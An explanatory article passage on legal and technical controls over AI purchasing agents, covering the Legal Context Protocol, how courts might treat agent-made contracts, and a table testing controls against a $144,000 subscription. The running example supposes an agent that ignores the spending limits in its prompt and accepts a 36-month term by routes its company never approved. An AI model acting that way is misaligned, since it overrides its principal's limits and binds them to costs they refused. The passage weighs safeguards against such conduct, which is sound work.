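The Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires, at minimum, that the seller put a small file with a link to its terms at a fixed address on its website. Sellers can also publish a hash of the terms. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates the hash itself, and stops if the two hashes don't match. If they match, it saves a copy of the terms and pays. If the seller later produces a different document, the buyer can show that its hash doesn't match the published one. For larger deals, the seller can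 require the buyer's digital signature on the terms.

The Legal Context Protocol records a transaction, but the buyer needs its own software to check the terms. The American Arbitration Association describes the protocol as an audit trail that doesn't block or slow a transaction, while PYMNTS reports that it halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The protocol's page on signed acceptance (*Level 3*) explains the difference. It recommends that the buyer's software compare the terms with the buyer's policy before signing, and refer commitments above a set threshold to a person.

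In the subscription dispute, that record could help the vendor more than the company, because it would prove that the agent accepted a 36-month term. A digital signature shows which key signed but not whether the agent had authority to use it, so the same page's claim that nobody can repudiate a digital signature on a verified document is too strong. The Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* warns counterparties not to assume that a signature resolves every question of authority.

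Adoption is voluntary. A seller bears the cost upfront but benefits only if a dispute arises, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm that discloses possible financial interests in the projects it covers.

### Have courts relied on any of this?

No known court decision has relied on a delegation credential, a payment mandate, a Legal Context Protocol record or the draft European terms to determine whether an AI agent bound its principal. The protocol's appendix states that there is no binding legal authority on whether an agent's acceptance of published terms commits the principal.

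Courts can use these records without a new doctrine. The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* predicts that they will apply existing law, though with costly and unpredictable results. A US court could admit a signed mandate as evidence, as it would an email, and use it to decide what the vendor knew. Enforcing the draft European terms would be even less novel, because courts routinely enforce agreements between businesses about how they will make later contracts.

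### The $144,000 subscription under each control

The table assumes that the company adds one control at a time and that the agent still tries to accept the 36-month subscription.

| Control | Would it prevent the commitment? | Would it improve the company's defence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits in the prompt only | No, the agent ignored them | Very little, since the vendor never saw them |
| No account with a signing service | No, the agent can accept by email or through the vendor account | Slightly, if the contract needs a signature |
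| Agent can draft but not send or click "accept" | Yes, unless a person sends the draft unread | Not needed if it works |
| $10,000 cap on each payment | No, each charge is $4,000 | No |
| $10,000 running budget for payments | No, it stops the third payment but not the debt | Little, though the failed payment may alert the company |
| Separate program that checks the full price and term before acceptance | Yes, if the agent has no other way to accept | Not needed if it works |
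| Release by a manager who sees only the agent's summary | Probably not | No, the approval helps the vendor |
| Release by a manager who reads the vendor's terms | Yes | Not needed if it works |
| Clear notice of the limits to the vendor | Only if the vendor refuses the order | Greatly |
| Notice in an email footer | Probably not | Slightly |
| "Subject to written approval" on every message | Usually, if the agent accepts by email | Greatly, until the company's conduct suggests otherwise |
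| Checkout mandate with a 12-month limit | Yes, if the vendor's software checks it | Greatly, if the vendor received it and ignored it |
| Legal Context Protocol record | No | Little, and it may help the vendor |
| Draft European terms with the limits written in | No, but they can release the company afterwards | Greatly, if the company gives any notice they require |

Controls that depend on the vendor are the hardest for a small company to obtain. A large buyer can insist on a framework agreement, but a small one usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms or buy elsewhere. The small company can still withhold the login and hold back the agent's outgoing email without anyone's consent.
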